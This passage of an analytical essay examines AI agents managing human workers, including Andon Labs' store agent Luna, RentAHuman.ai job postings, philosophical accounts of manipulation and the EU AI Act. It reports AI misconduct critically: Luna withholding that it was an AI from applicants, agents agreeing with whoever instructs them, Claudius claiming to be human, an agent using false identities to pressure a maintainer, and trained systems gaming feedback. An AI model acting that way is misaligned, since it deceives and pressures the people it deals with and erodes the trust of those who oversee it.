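A more serious allegation, reported by the business magazine Success, is that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired. The Next Web's long account of the store doesn't mention this. Without confirmation or details of the applicants' experience and duties, the allegation is too weak to support a conclusion. If true, it would be evidence of discrimination rather than manipulation.

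### Seventeen late arrivals

One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and, on a day when nobody else was working, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but had lost track of it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee had also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

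Andon Labs described what happened next in a blog post of 14 August 2026, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". TIME published a report on the logs the same day (Perrigo 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*). The Russian magazine Profil relays much of that report in *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*.

A member of the lab's staff asked Luna to find and study the handbook. Luna noticed the repeated lateness and recommended a formal warning. The staff member then told it that the employee had already had several formal talks in person, and asked it to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this worker. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs the lab, admitted to TIME that this was a leading question. Luna checked the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general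 unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised them to do it in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

The Next Web reports instead that Luna had already spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. This is hard to reconcile with the logs as Profil relays them, since a person had to tell Luna about the earlier talks. It seems more likely that people had handled the discipline.

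Luna's messages to late workers are stronger evidence of leniency than its first recommendation, since a manager who didn't know about the earlier talks could reasonably have started with a formal warning. In July, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late, went silent, and opened the shop after 91 minutes. News Anyway reports that Luna answered "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue". LobsterBlog, a commentary newsletter, counts 27 late arrivals that Luna answered with "no worries".

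Luna wrote strict rules but was lenient when it talked to the people who broke them. This is partly because it forgot the handbook. Another reason may be that language models tend to go along with whoever is talking to them. Luna reassured the late worker, who wanted reassurance, and dismissed the employee after a staff member hinted at dismissal. If that is right, an AI manager will be roughly as harsh as the person instructing it wants, which fits what Köbis and colleagues found, that models usually cheated when someone told them to. The case can't confirm this, because the employee's record gave Luna good grounds for dismissal whoever was asking.

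### The same decision with other models

Reports disagree about which version of Claude was in use. The Next Web reported on 15 August that Luna is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs said in its 14 August announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it decided to dismiss the employee. News Anyway reports that Claude Fable 5 was in use during the incident in July. Andon Labs should know best which model made the decision, and the other reports could be right about other dates if the lab changed models. In that case, "Luna" would refer to several successive models, and its conduct in April may be a poor guide to its conduct in July.

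The lab also replayed the scenario with seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four of the seven recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models tended to do so more consistently. Three runs are too few to show that a model is consistent. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of doing so in all three runs, and one that recommends it half the time has a 12.5% chance.

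The replay may also have included the leading question, in which case it tested whether the models would agree with a person who had more or less made up his mind. A better test of an AI manager would give it the raw shift records without a question and see whether it acted. By Andon Labs' account, Luna would have failed that test. "We had to remind her to act," the lab wrote in its post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

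### How much the leniency proves

Petersson told Business Insider that the experiment had not shown "that the AI would be more ruthless" or worse for the employee. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to pursue goals, and that letting these models dismiss workers as well might lead to a future nobody wants to live in. Both remarks could be true, since the first is about one decision and the second is about where training is heading. The replay only slightly supports the second, because dismissing someone who is late for three quarters of their shifts isn't ruthless, and the more capable models may have judged the case better.

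Luna's leniency is more surprising given the store's finances. The store's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, an average of almost $7,800 a month. Luna was missing its only target, yet nothing in the published accounts suggests that it pressed the staff to work harder or longer.

But Luna had few ways to do so. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna couldn't hold back a bonus or offer less to someone who needed money that night. It also couldn't dismiss anyone by itself. The lab wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added, "For now" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A delivery platform's software, by contrast, controls pay and access to work, and it contacts couriers while they are deciding whether to stop, a decision that shop assistants on fixed shifts seldom face.

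Luna also lacked the kind of learning loop that a delivery platform has. Its profit target came from its instructions, and it ran on models that Anthropic had trained for general use. It had only a handful of workers to learn from and couldn't keep track of its own handbook. The case is therefore some evidence of how current models behave when told to make money, but almost none of what a system would do after training on workers' compliance.

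The number of workers is also tiny. Luna had hired three before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires. Even if an agent of this kind would pressure one worker in ten, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three experienced it.

The lab also monitors Luna. A separate program continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can step in through Slack. Petersson said that the lab would overrule an illegal or unethical decision. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the lab's earlier network of vending machines was small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. A company with 500 shops could not do that. It could keep the automatic monitor, but a program that looks for broken rules will miss any influence that the rules allow. For example, Luna broke no rule by not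 telling applicants that it was an AI, unless its instructions required it to tell them.

Most of the evidence comes from the lab, which benefits from attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the shop has no clear purpose except as marketing for the company behind it. The suspicion is fair, but a lab that only wanted a dramatic story would have had little reason to publicise the reminder or admit to the leading question.

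The workers agreed that Luna was lenient but differed on what it was like to work for it. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", under a boss who was "a damn near non-entity", but he was bothered that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. Another told TIME that a human boss would probably have dismissed the colleague sooner, but found working for an AI disgusting and stayed because he needed a job. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also reports that workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". If a company surveyed such workers only about pressure, the results would be good but would miss what at least one of them minded most.

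### Managers that people can talk round

Andon Labs' other agents have also confused people more than they have controlled them. In April 2026 the lab opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

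Workers who laugh at their manager in front of customers are unlikely to follow a bad instruction just because the manager gave it. This fits the experiments in which people obeyed an AI less than a human. But the eggs were an easy mistake to catch, since anyone in the kitchen could see there was no stove. A barista would find it much harder to judge a claim about next week's demand, or about how her sales compare with those of colleagues she never meets.

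An earlier agent, Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom in a project with Andon Labs. The Next Web reports that it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version earned more, but Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and imposters. An agent that customers can talk into a bad sale may not be good at persuading workers to accept bad shifts, although the persuasion experiments suggest that a model could out-argue champion debaters and still be easy to fool.

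An AI manager can also harm workers through incompetence, without pressuring them. When two doctors visited Andon Market in June to buy mugs, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. An employee in that position has to turn customers away and take the blame for a decision that only the software can make.

### A marketplace where software hires people

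Andon's workers have an employer with an address and a lawyer, but workers on RentAHuman.ai may not know who or what is paying them. The website opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 tasks, or "bounties", that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February, posted over about two weeks.

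Each posting carried a code that showed how it had reached the site. People using the website in a browser apparently posted 204 of them. The other 99, or 32.7%, came from software, either through a programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other programs. A person can write a script or tell an agent what to post, so these 99 postings were not necessarily decisions by AI agents to hire someone. The true share of automated postings could also be higher, since a program can operate a browser. Some accounts behaved like software. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart.

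Based on the paper's figures, software's share of postings also fell from about 39% in the launch week to 24% afterwards, so the overall 32.7% partly reflects early enthusiasts trying out a new site.

Workers couldn't see any of this. The site's field for poster type read "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came from software. Luna kept quiet about being an AI, but here the marketplace's own label was unreliable for every employer.

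Mehta and Deshkumar each read all the tasks and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class | Tasks | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier with location data attached |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places available |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register on a cryptocurrency exchange through someone's link |
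| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as somebody else |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passwords |

The classes add up to 35 abusive tasks, but the paper counts 51 when it tests automatic screening rules, and it doesn't explain the difference. Its headline price of $25 per worker is the median for all tasks. Most of the abusive tasks were in classes with lower medians. The paper also reports an agreement score of 0.86 between the two readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about 24 tasks, which would put the score nearer 0.75. That is still decent agreement, but the counts are rough.

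The largest class is also the most doubtful. In seven of its tasks, workers had to phone an organisation, apparently a public library, and report back to a program. Another task, from an agent called "Clawdia", was to meet someone at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. These tasks appear to be errands, though Mehta and Deshkumar are right that a stalker or a burglar could use the same method.

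Mehta and Deshkumar's clearest finding about the treatment of workers comes from a small test. One of them applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. In the site's data, 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no worker officially assigned. They conclude that posters often get the work done at the application stage and then disappear. But posters could also have closed tasks by hand after nobody suitable applied, and one unpaid task isn't enough to show which happened more often.

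If posters do this on purpose, they are exploiting the false belief that proof of work will lead to payment. This tactic needs no psychological profile or clever message. It is closer to an old-fashioned swindle than to the message about $150.

Mehta and Deshkumar classified the work that posters requested, not how anyone got workers to do it. They couldn't see private messages between posters and workers, so their data wouldn't show whether an agent had begged, threatened or flattered the workers it hired.

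Agents on such a site probably have little economic reason to pressure workers at first, because they have plenty of applicants to choose from. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for each of the 12,049 places in the 303 tasks, and the typical task drew 29 applications. Pressure would be more useful later in a job, when a worker has done half of it and a replacement would have to start again, or when she discovers that the task is fraudulent and wants to stop. The question of who is responsible for what an agent has directed her to do also arises then.

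An incident outside paid work comes closer to pressure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. A worker who needs an agent's next payment might find it harder to refuse.

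## When influence over a worker is wrong

Luna didn't mention in its job listing that it was an AI. It told no lie and threatened nobody, so if it wronged the applicants, it did so by letting them assume their boss would be a person. Influence that exploits a false belief fits the working definition of manipulation, but the definition doesn't explain why manipulation is bad. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which lead to different judgments about the messages a platform sends its workers.

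### Four accounts of manipulation

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an action manipulative if it does too little to engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He thinks manipulation is wrong because it insults people's autonomy and dignity, and because it may lead them to serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. The couriers in the worked example who lost 83 cents each while the firm made money suffered the second wrong.

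The weak point of this definition is the phrase "too little". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation* that how much an influence should engage someone's reasoning is itself a moral question. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper into releasing a hostage. If the trick was justified, it engaged the kidnapper's reasoning as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. It seems more accurate to call it justified manipulation.

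Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that people's states of mind have ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view holds that a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to define manipulation.

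The relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, so a dispatcher who wrongly believes that hospital patients are waiting for their dinner doesn't manipulate a courier by telling her so. In 2025 Noggle revised the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. This change is meant to include nagging and emotional blackmail, which pressure people without necessarily tricking them.

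Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who gives in to a threat knows why she did it, but someone who has been manipulated doesn't fully understand why she acted, so the decision is less her own. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, often one they have identified in a particular person. A person who can see the influence can weigh it like any other fact, so on this view, friends who parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink are tempting him but not manipulating him.

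In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she still cancels the trip out of guilt.

His other argument matters more for workers. If manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. A courier who failed to notice might then seem partly to blame, and governments might teach workers to spot tricks instead of restraining the companies that use them. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also criticising "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can use such strategies even if some couriers notice them.

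Klenk proposes that a manipulator uses some method to get a person to do something, without caring whether the method shows her any reasons she has for doing it. He first called this "carelessness", but in a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers "indifference" because "careless" suggested somebody lazy instead of a clever trickster. Manipulation in this sense isn't automatically wrong. For example, parents do it to small children who can't yet follow the reasons.

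### Four messages to a courier

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose the courier has earned $143 and is about to log off, and the app sends her one of these messages:

- Her own target: she typed $150 into the app this morning because her rent is due, and it tells her that she is $7 short.
- An invented target: she never set a target, and the app tells her that she is only $7 away from $150.
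- A timed offer: the app truthfully offers her a nearby order that pays $8, but sends the offer in her tenth hour because tired couriers accept more often.
- A false alarm: the app tells her that a family will go without dinner if she stops, although another courier is free around the corner.

Suppose also, for now, that a product team designed all four messages and understands how they work.

| Message | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
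|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own target | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if the team didn't care whether it gave her a reason |
| An invented target | Borderline | Manipulation, if the team thinks the figure is irrelevant | Not manipulation, if every courier gets it | Manipulation |
| A timed offer | Manipulation | Manipulation, if she accepts against her own better judgement | Manipulation | Manipulation |
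| A false alarm | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, if she believes it | Manipulation |

These entries apply the four accounts, whose authors might not accept every entry. Only the invented target comes from a case that one of those authors discusses directly.

The false alarm is the easiest case. Sunstein gave a comic version in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He told his interviewer how sad he would be if people disliked his book, mentioned his two children and two dogs, and then admitted that this was manipulation. But if the message to the courier were true and a family would go hungry, the verdicts would differ. Susser and colleagues think that an open guilt trip coerces someone who can't resist it, and that someone who could resist but gives in has acted for a bad reason. They don't call either case manipulation.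 Noggle would ask whether guilt suits the situation, and it arguably doesn't, because the courier isn't to blame for the platform's shortage of couriers.

Susser and colleagues discuss Uber's use of the invented target. They conclude that the prompts about round figures weren't manipulative, since they were neither hidden nor much tailored to individuals. They reach the same tentative view of Uber's queued trips, which drivers could see and understand. But they think Uber clearly manipulated drivers with maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand.

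This seems too lenient towards the round figures. A driver can see that the app is encouraging her to take another trip, but she may not know that somebody chose the figure because people hate stopping just short of a round number. Susser and colleagues themselves count an influence as hidden if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on, and a driver might reasonably assume that a goal on her earnings screen means something. Still, a driver who knows the trick and likes round numbers has little to complain about.

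The timed offer is the hardest to catch, because every word of it is true and an inspector who read it would find nothing wrong. Susser and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which Uber times its prompts to when a driver is desperate because her bills are coming due. They say that manipulation would be a worry if the timing were hidden from her. Noggle's original account has trouble counting the timed offer as manipulation, since the courier believes nothing false and the order is relevant to her choice. His revised account applies if she had decided to go home and gives in against her own judgement. Even then, one can ask whether the team caused her mistake or only waited for the hour when she was likely to make it.

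Only Klenk might object to reminding the rider of her own target. On Klenk's account, the reminder is manipulation if the team would have sent any message that kept her riding, even though this one is useful to her. That verdict sounds odd, but the team's indifference matters because it may later find a message that works better and is no use to her.

### Can a learning program manipulate anyone?

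If a program had chosen the message instead of the product team, by trying forty and keeping whichever worked, the courier would still read the same words and lose the same evening. The verdicts under Sunstein's 2016 definition wouldn't change, because it describes an action and not the mind behind it. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) refers instead to influence that doesn't respect the victim's capacity for choice, which is harder to apply to a program that can't respect anyone.

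Noggle's original account of manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray. A contextual bandit only compares acceptance rates, so it makes no such attempt. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. The program has no such intention, but the company might. Even though nobody chose the trick, managers intend the influence to be hidden if they know that the program picks messages to suit each courier and decide not to tell the couriers.

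Klenk's definition covers every message a bandit sends, assuming that a program can have an aim in the relevant sense, which Klenk leaves open. The program would send each message whether or not it gave couriers a reason, so even an honest note that three orders are waiting nearby counts as manipulation. Klenk can accept this result because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. But a regulator who banned manipulation in his sense would ban the whole learning loop, including its good messages. The idea of indifference is better for describing what is wrong with the loop than for telling its good messages from its bad ones.

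The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes focusing on influence that isn't accidental, rather than looking for intention in the program. The program's choice of message isn't accidental, since it sends the message because of its effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues proposed a similar approach, treating a system as having intent if one can understand it as planning around its effects on people.

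The requirement for humans may also be weaker than Noggle's account suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others through recklessness, by aiming to get their way without caring how, even if they are unaware of this aim. If she is right, a reckless manager differs less from an indifferent program than it first appears.

The question of intent is less abstract for agents built on language models, because they write down reasons. Luna wrote that revealing it was an AI would deter good applicants, and GPT-4 wrote that it should make up an excuse. If a human recruiter had written the same, nobody would doubt the intent. However, an agent's written reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, the trained model usually justified its harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own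 good. Someone who sincerely believed that wouldn't be a manipulator under Noggle's original account, so a person or AI that is good at rationalising might not count as one.

For the worker, it makes little difference whether the program "really" manipulates her. The answer matters mostly for blame.

### The defence of steering workers

Management consists of influencing people, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. Susser and colleagues describe the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She could argue that evening shoppers will bring them commission, or offer overtime pay. She could also threaten to dismiss anyone who refuses, or bluff about having the power to do so. All four would influence the team, but hardly anyone would object to the overtime pay or defend the bluff.

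A better defence, though still not a sufficient one, is that every interface has to present choices somehow. Something has to be at the top of the courier's screen, so it might as well be the next order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car in which passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door. He wasn't entitled to bump his rival deliberately just because some bumping was inevitable.

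The company can't work out from the analogy which layout it may use. It could let couriers choose the layout themselves, or it could test several and keep the one that results in the fewest couriers saying, when asked the next morning, that they regret their evening. Either way, the company has to be willing to give up the layout with the highest acceptance rate.

Some influence of this kind helps workers. A default that logs couriers off after ten hours would protect those who mean to stop but keep working. Sarah Skwire, whose comment the encyclopedia discusses, suggests that critics are too quick to call choices irrational because they wouldn't make them themselves. A courier may enjoy collecting badges, and it would be condescending to tell her that she only thinks she does.

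Manipulation can be in the worker's interest. Suppose an app makes a rider feel guilty about his children to get him off the road when he is too tired to ride safely. On a common philosophical view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the app's use of guilt might be justified, though a plain warning would be better if it worked.

Thaler and Sunstein had in mind planners who want people to choose well by their own standards, but a platform has a financial stake in what its workers choose. Susser and colleagues explain that Uber's drivers do best when many passengers compete for few drivers, because fares rise, while Uber does best with plenty of drivers and low prices. A prompt that helps the company may or may not help the driver.

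One way to check is to see what the app does when the two interests diverge. An app that reminds the courier of her target at $143 could also tell her when she reaches it at $150, and show the log-off button on the same screen. If it sends nothing at $150, or suggests a new target of $175, it was using her aim to serve the company's. It could also tell her when her earnings over the last hour, after petrol, have fallen to $9. An auditor could check the records of sent messages for both notices without guessing at anyone's intentions.

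Workers' agreement to the job is also a poor defence for manipulating them. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and the same reasoning applies here. If a trick got the courier to accept tonight's order, her acceptance can't justify the trick. Her agreement when she signed up does little more to justify it, because the program had no data about her then and nobody could have told her which of her weaknesses it would find.

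A worker who will lose her flat without an income may agree to almost anything, so her agreement is weak evidence that the terms are fair. It still counts for something, because otherwise poor people could never validly accept a job, and refusing to hire them would hardly show them more respect.

Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Poker players accept bluffing as part of the game. Workers accept that a boss will give instructions and offer bonuses, but few would say they had accepted lies about what a shift will pay.

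### Unfair terms and unchecked power

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never just because it is manipulation. Even if she is mistaken about some cases, a company could remove every manipulative feature from its app and still wrong its workers.

Influence over a worker can be wrong because it exploits her. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer analysed exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argued that this can happen even when she agrees to the deal and gains from it. Suppose a platform offers £9 for a trip to a driver who needs money tonight, and the ordinary price of £11 to one who doesn't. If the first driver would have accepted £8, she gains £1 from the trip instead of the £3 she would have gained at the ordinary price, and the platform keeps the other £2 because she is short of money. Explaining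 this to her would not make the price fairer.

Wertheimer's standard of fairness was the price that a competitive market would produce, where neither side can take special advantage of the other. The standard is hard to apply to a town with a single delivery platform. It may also set fair pay too low when several companies compete for workers who all urgently need money, because the going rate then reflects that need.

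Wertheimer also raised a puzzle about his own view. The platform had no duty to offer the driver any trip, and she prefers £9 to nothing, so it is hard to see how making the offer could be worse than ignoring her. One answer is that the platform takes on a duty to treat her fairly by doing business with her. In this case, £9 and nothing were also not the only options, since the platform was willing to pay somebody else £11 for the same trip.

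In the worked example, the couriers whom the message persuades are worse off than that driver. The pay is worth less to them than what they give up to do the work, so they would have done better to refuse. The message both harms them and exploits them in Wertheimer's sense.

A person can be dominated without getting a bad deal. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in her life at will, with nothing forcing him to consider her interests. The standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master never beats him, but the slave isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

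James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad apply this idea to ride-hailing and food delivery in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*. They argue that certain algorithms can create new relationships of domination, in which owners and managers dominate workers through a system of people and software. A platform that can change the pay formula overnight or close a worker's account without a proper appeal has this kind of power over the worker, even when it does neither.

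Almost every job involves some unchecked power, so the objection has to be about how much. A courier who works through three apps is less exposed to it than one who has a single app and a loan on her scooter. But the concern about unchecked power explains why Luna's leniency is only partly reassuring. An AI manager that answers every late arrival with "no stress" could still dominate its staff if it made the final decisions about their jobs. Luna didn't have that power, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal and the lab guaranteed the workers' pay.

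Manipulation, exploitation and domination also have different remedies. A company can stop manipulating workers by changing its messages or the objective behind them, and stop exploiting them by paying more. Neither change would end domination, because workers would still need some control over the system. Wikipedia's contributors had such control when they took their complaints about ClueBot to a committee that could limit what the bot did.

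Domination may also affect how harshly we should judge workers' own tricks. The drivers at Reagan National Airport who switched off their apps together made the software register a false shortage. They misled a pricing system rather than a person, though passengers paid higher fares as a result. Greenspan observes that people in subordinate positions sometimes manipulate others because they can't get what they want openly. That is a reason to judge the drivers more leniently, but it doesn't apply to Uber.

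### What constant personal adjustment changes

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that software continually adjusts using large amounts of data. As Susser and colleagues explain it, the software refines each person's choices using what it learns about her and the population as a whole. An ordinary nudge, like putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, is the same for everybody and does not change.

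A good foreman also adapts to people. He knows who has school fees to pay and who can't refuse a favour, and he changes his approach if it stops working. A company could reasonably ask why such tailoring and adjustment should be worse when software does them.

Affecting more workers mostly makes a wrong larger without changing its kind, unless the scale also gives the manager more power. If it is slightly wrong to talk one tired courier into another delivery, doing it to 100,000 couriers is about 100,000 times as bad. But a platform that employs most of a city's couriers can also change what counts as normal there, whereas twenty people mistreated by a foreman are still free to work elsewhere.

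Personalisation can affect whether influence counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues describe targeting as making manipulation worse, not as part of what defines it. Yet they excuse Uber's use of round figures partly because all drivers got much the same message, and they would worry about a prompt secretly tied to a driver's bills. The most natural explanation is that personalisation can hide why a courier got a particular message. If the app told her, "We're showing you this because you often continue when you're close to a round number", the message would still be personal but much less manipulative.

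Constant adjustment makes it harder for workers to defend themselves. People normally learn from being fooled. A courier who has worked out why the app mentions $150 can ignore the line from then on and warn her friends. But if the program replaces the line once it stops working, what she has learned is soon out of date. An explanation of how the system works goes out of date in the same way.

A program can also infer things about her from other people's records. Data on 10,000 couriers with records like hers may show that they tend to give in during the ninth hour after two bad nights. She may not know this about herself. The foreman learns about her only from what she tells him or what he sees her do, and she usually has some idea of what he knows.

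This is probably the strongest argument that hypernudging is wrong in a new way and not just to a greater degree, but it depends on systems being good at tailoring their influence to each worker. In large political experiments, personalisation added little to persuasion, and the German fashion shop needed economists to specify what its program should look for. If a system's tailoring mostly doesn't work, a courier has lost some privacy and perhaps some dignity, but little control over her evening.

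### Who answers for it

A courier knows whom to blame if a human dispatcher lies to her, but if an AI manager does, everyone involved may be able to blame someone else. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by a machine whose behaviour its manufacturer can neither control nor foresee. Business ethicists use an older term, the "problem of many hands", for the related case where so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual seems responsible.

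Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies both ideas to crimes in which an AI agent hires people through sites such as Fiverr, Upwork and RentAHuman. The agent has no legal personality and no guilty mind. Its developer can't predict what it will do for a particular user, the user can't predict how it will carry out the request, and the worker may not know what the job is for.

The same chain can produce manipulation that isn't a crime. Suppose a concert promoter tells an agent to fill a hall by Friday. The agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which hires twenty people to hand out flyers. When one of the workers wants to go home, the second agent falsely tells her that the others will lose their pay if she stops. A colleague who believes the claim repeats it to her. The promoter never sees the message, and the company that developed the model doesn't know about the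 concert.

The promoter's excuse is weaker than it looks. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a crowd is responsible for a bite even if he couldn't predict the victim, because he could predict that the dog might bite somebody. In experiments, systems rewarded for steering or pleasing people learned to exploit them, so a company that rewards an AI manager only for completed work can't convincingly claim that nobody could have foreseen manipulation. This fits one of the encyclopedia's suggestions, that when an algorithm manipulates without intending to, the manipulation can be traced to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

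For a delivery platform, most of the responsibility belongs to the company that deploys the system, because it chose the objective, keeps the profit and holds the records that would reveal the problem. Giving the system a vague instruction shouldn't reduce the company's share. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far more when they could give a machine a vague goal, so vagueness seems to help people excuse their own cheating.

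The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what went wrong. If a model invents an emergency when someone has only asked it to keep couriers working, its developer could have tested for that and trained against it. If the model writes forty honest messages and the platform's software selects the one that works best on tired people, the developer is much less responsible.

Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for both users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. He would also hold developers liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. He considers holding the agents responsible, but finds this unsatisfying in practice. His proposal makes sense for the users who set agents to work, but it seems harsh on the workers, who see less of the plan than anyone else. A person who photographs a building for $10, for example,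 has little chance of finding out why somebody wants the picture.

None of this helps if nobody can identify the person who set the agent to work. On RentAHuman, the listing labeled the poster "human" even when software had posted the task, and the poster who took Mehta and Deshkumar's proof of work disappeared without paying. In such cases the marketplace is the only party the worker can find. It decides whether posters have to identify themselves, so it should be responsible for what happens when they don't.

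## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Suppose a delivery app shows one false countdown to a customer and another to her courier. European consumer law protects the customer. An authority only has to show that the countdown is likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The courier isn't buying anything, so she has to rely on laws about employment, personal data or AI, most of which legislators wrote to address other problems.

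The EU's AI Act comes closest to filling the gap. Article 5 has banned some uses of AI outright since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. The bans on manipulation and exploitation protect everyone, including workers, but they apply only where the harm is significant, a condition that consumer law doesn't have.

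### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
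- That choice causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The European Commission, citing a 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, says the ban also covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or learn to game the feedback people give them. So a company couldn't defend itself by showing that no employee chose the technique. It could argue that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken proper precautions, which the Commission accepts as a defence. But the manipulation isn't incidental if a program keeps sending a message because the message raises acceptance.

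A trick that people designed may escape the AI Act's ban more easily than one a program learned, because the Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Article 5 probably doesn't apply if a product team programs the app to send "You're only $7 away from $150" to every courier who logs off with $140 or more, but it might apply if a program learns to send the same message.

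Suppose a program did learn it, with the figures from the earlier worked example. The message exploits a bias, so it plausibly counts as a manipulative technique, and it changes behaviour, since acceptance rises from 30% to 55%. It is harder to show that the message impairs the courier's ability to make an informed decision, because it is true and she can see what the order pays. But the Commission says that an informed decision requires people to understand how the system may affect their behaviour, and she doesn't know why the app sent her that line.

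The case would probably fail on harm. A courier loses about 83 cents each time she gives in, or $417 a year if she does so twice a night. Across 100,000 couriers, that comes to nearly $42 million. The Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a system affects and how the harm accumulates, but it says the effect on each person must be significant. A large total therefore can't make up for small individual losses. Losing $417 could be serious for a courier who is behind on her rent, but an authority would struggle to show that it is serious for most couriers.

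Injuries would make a stronger case. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a Technical University of Dresden study which found that delivery riders in Germany averaged nearly one traffic accident a year, and about five in their first year. Suppose a rider works 1,500 hours a year and has one accident, and messages keep her out for another half-hour on 250 nights. Even if those extra 125 hours are no more dangerous than the rest, they would add about one accident a year for every twelve such riders. But the Commission doesn't count bruises or temporary discomfort as significant harm, so an authority would also need to know how many of the accidents were serious.

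### A worker in debt

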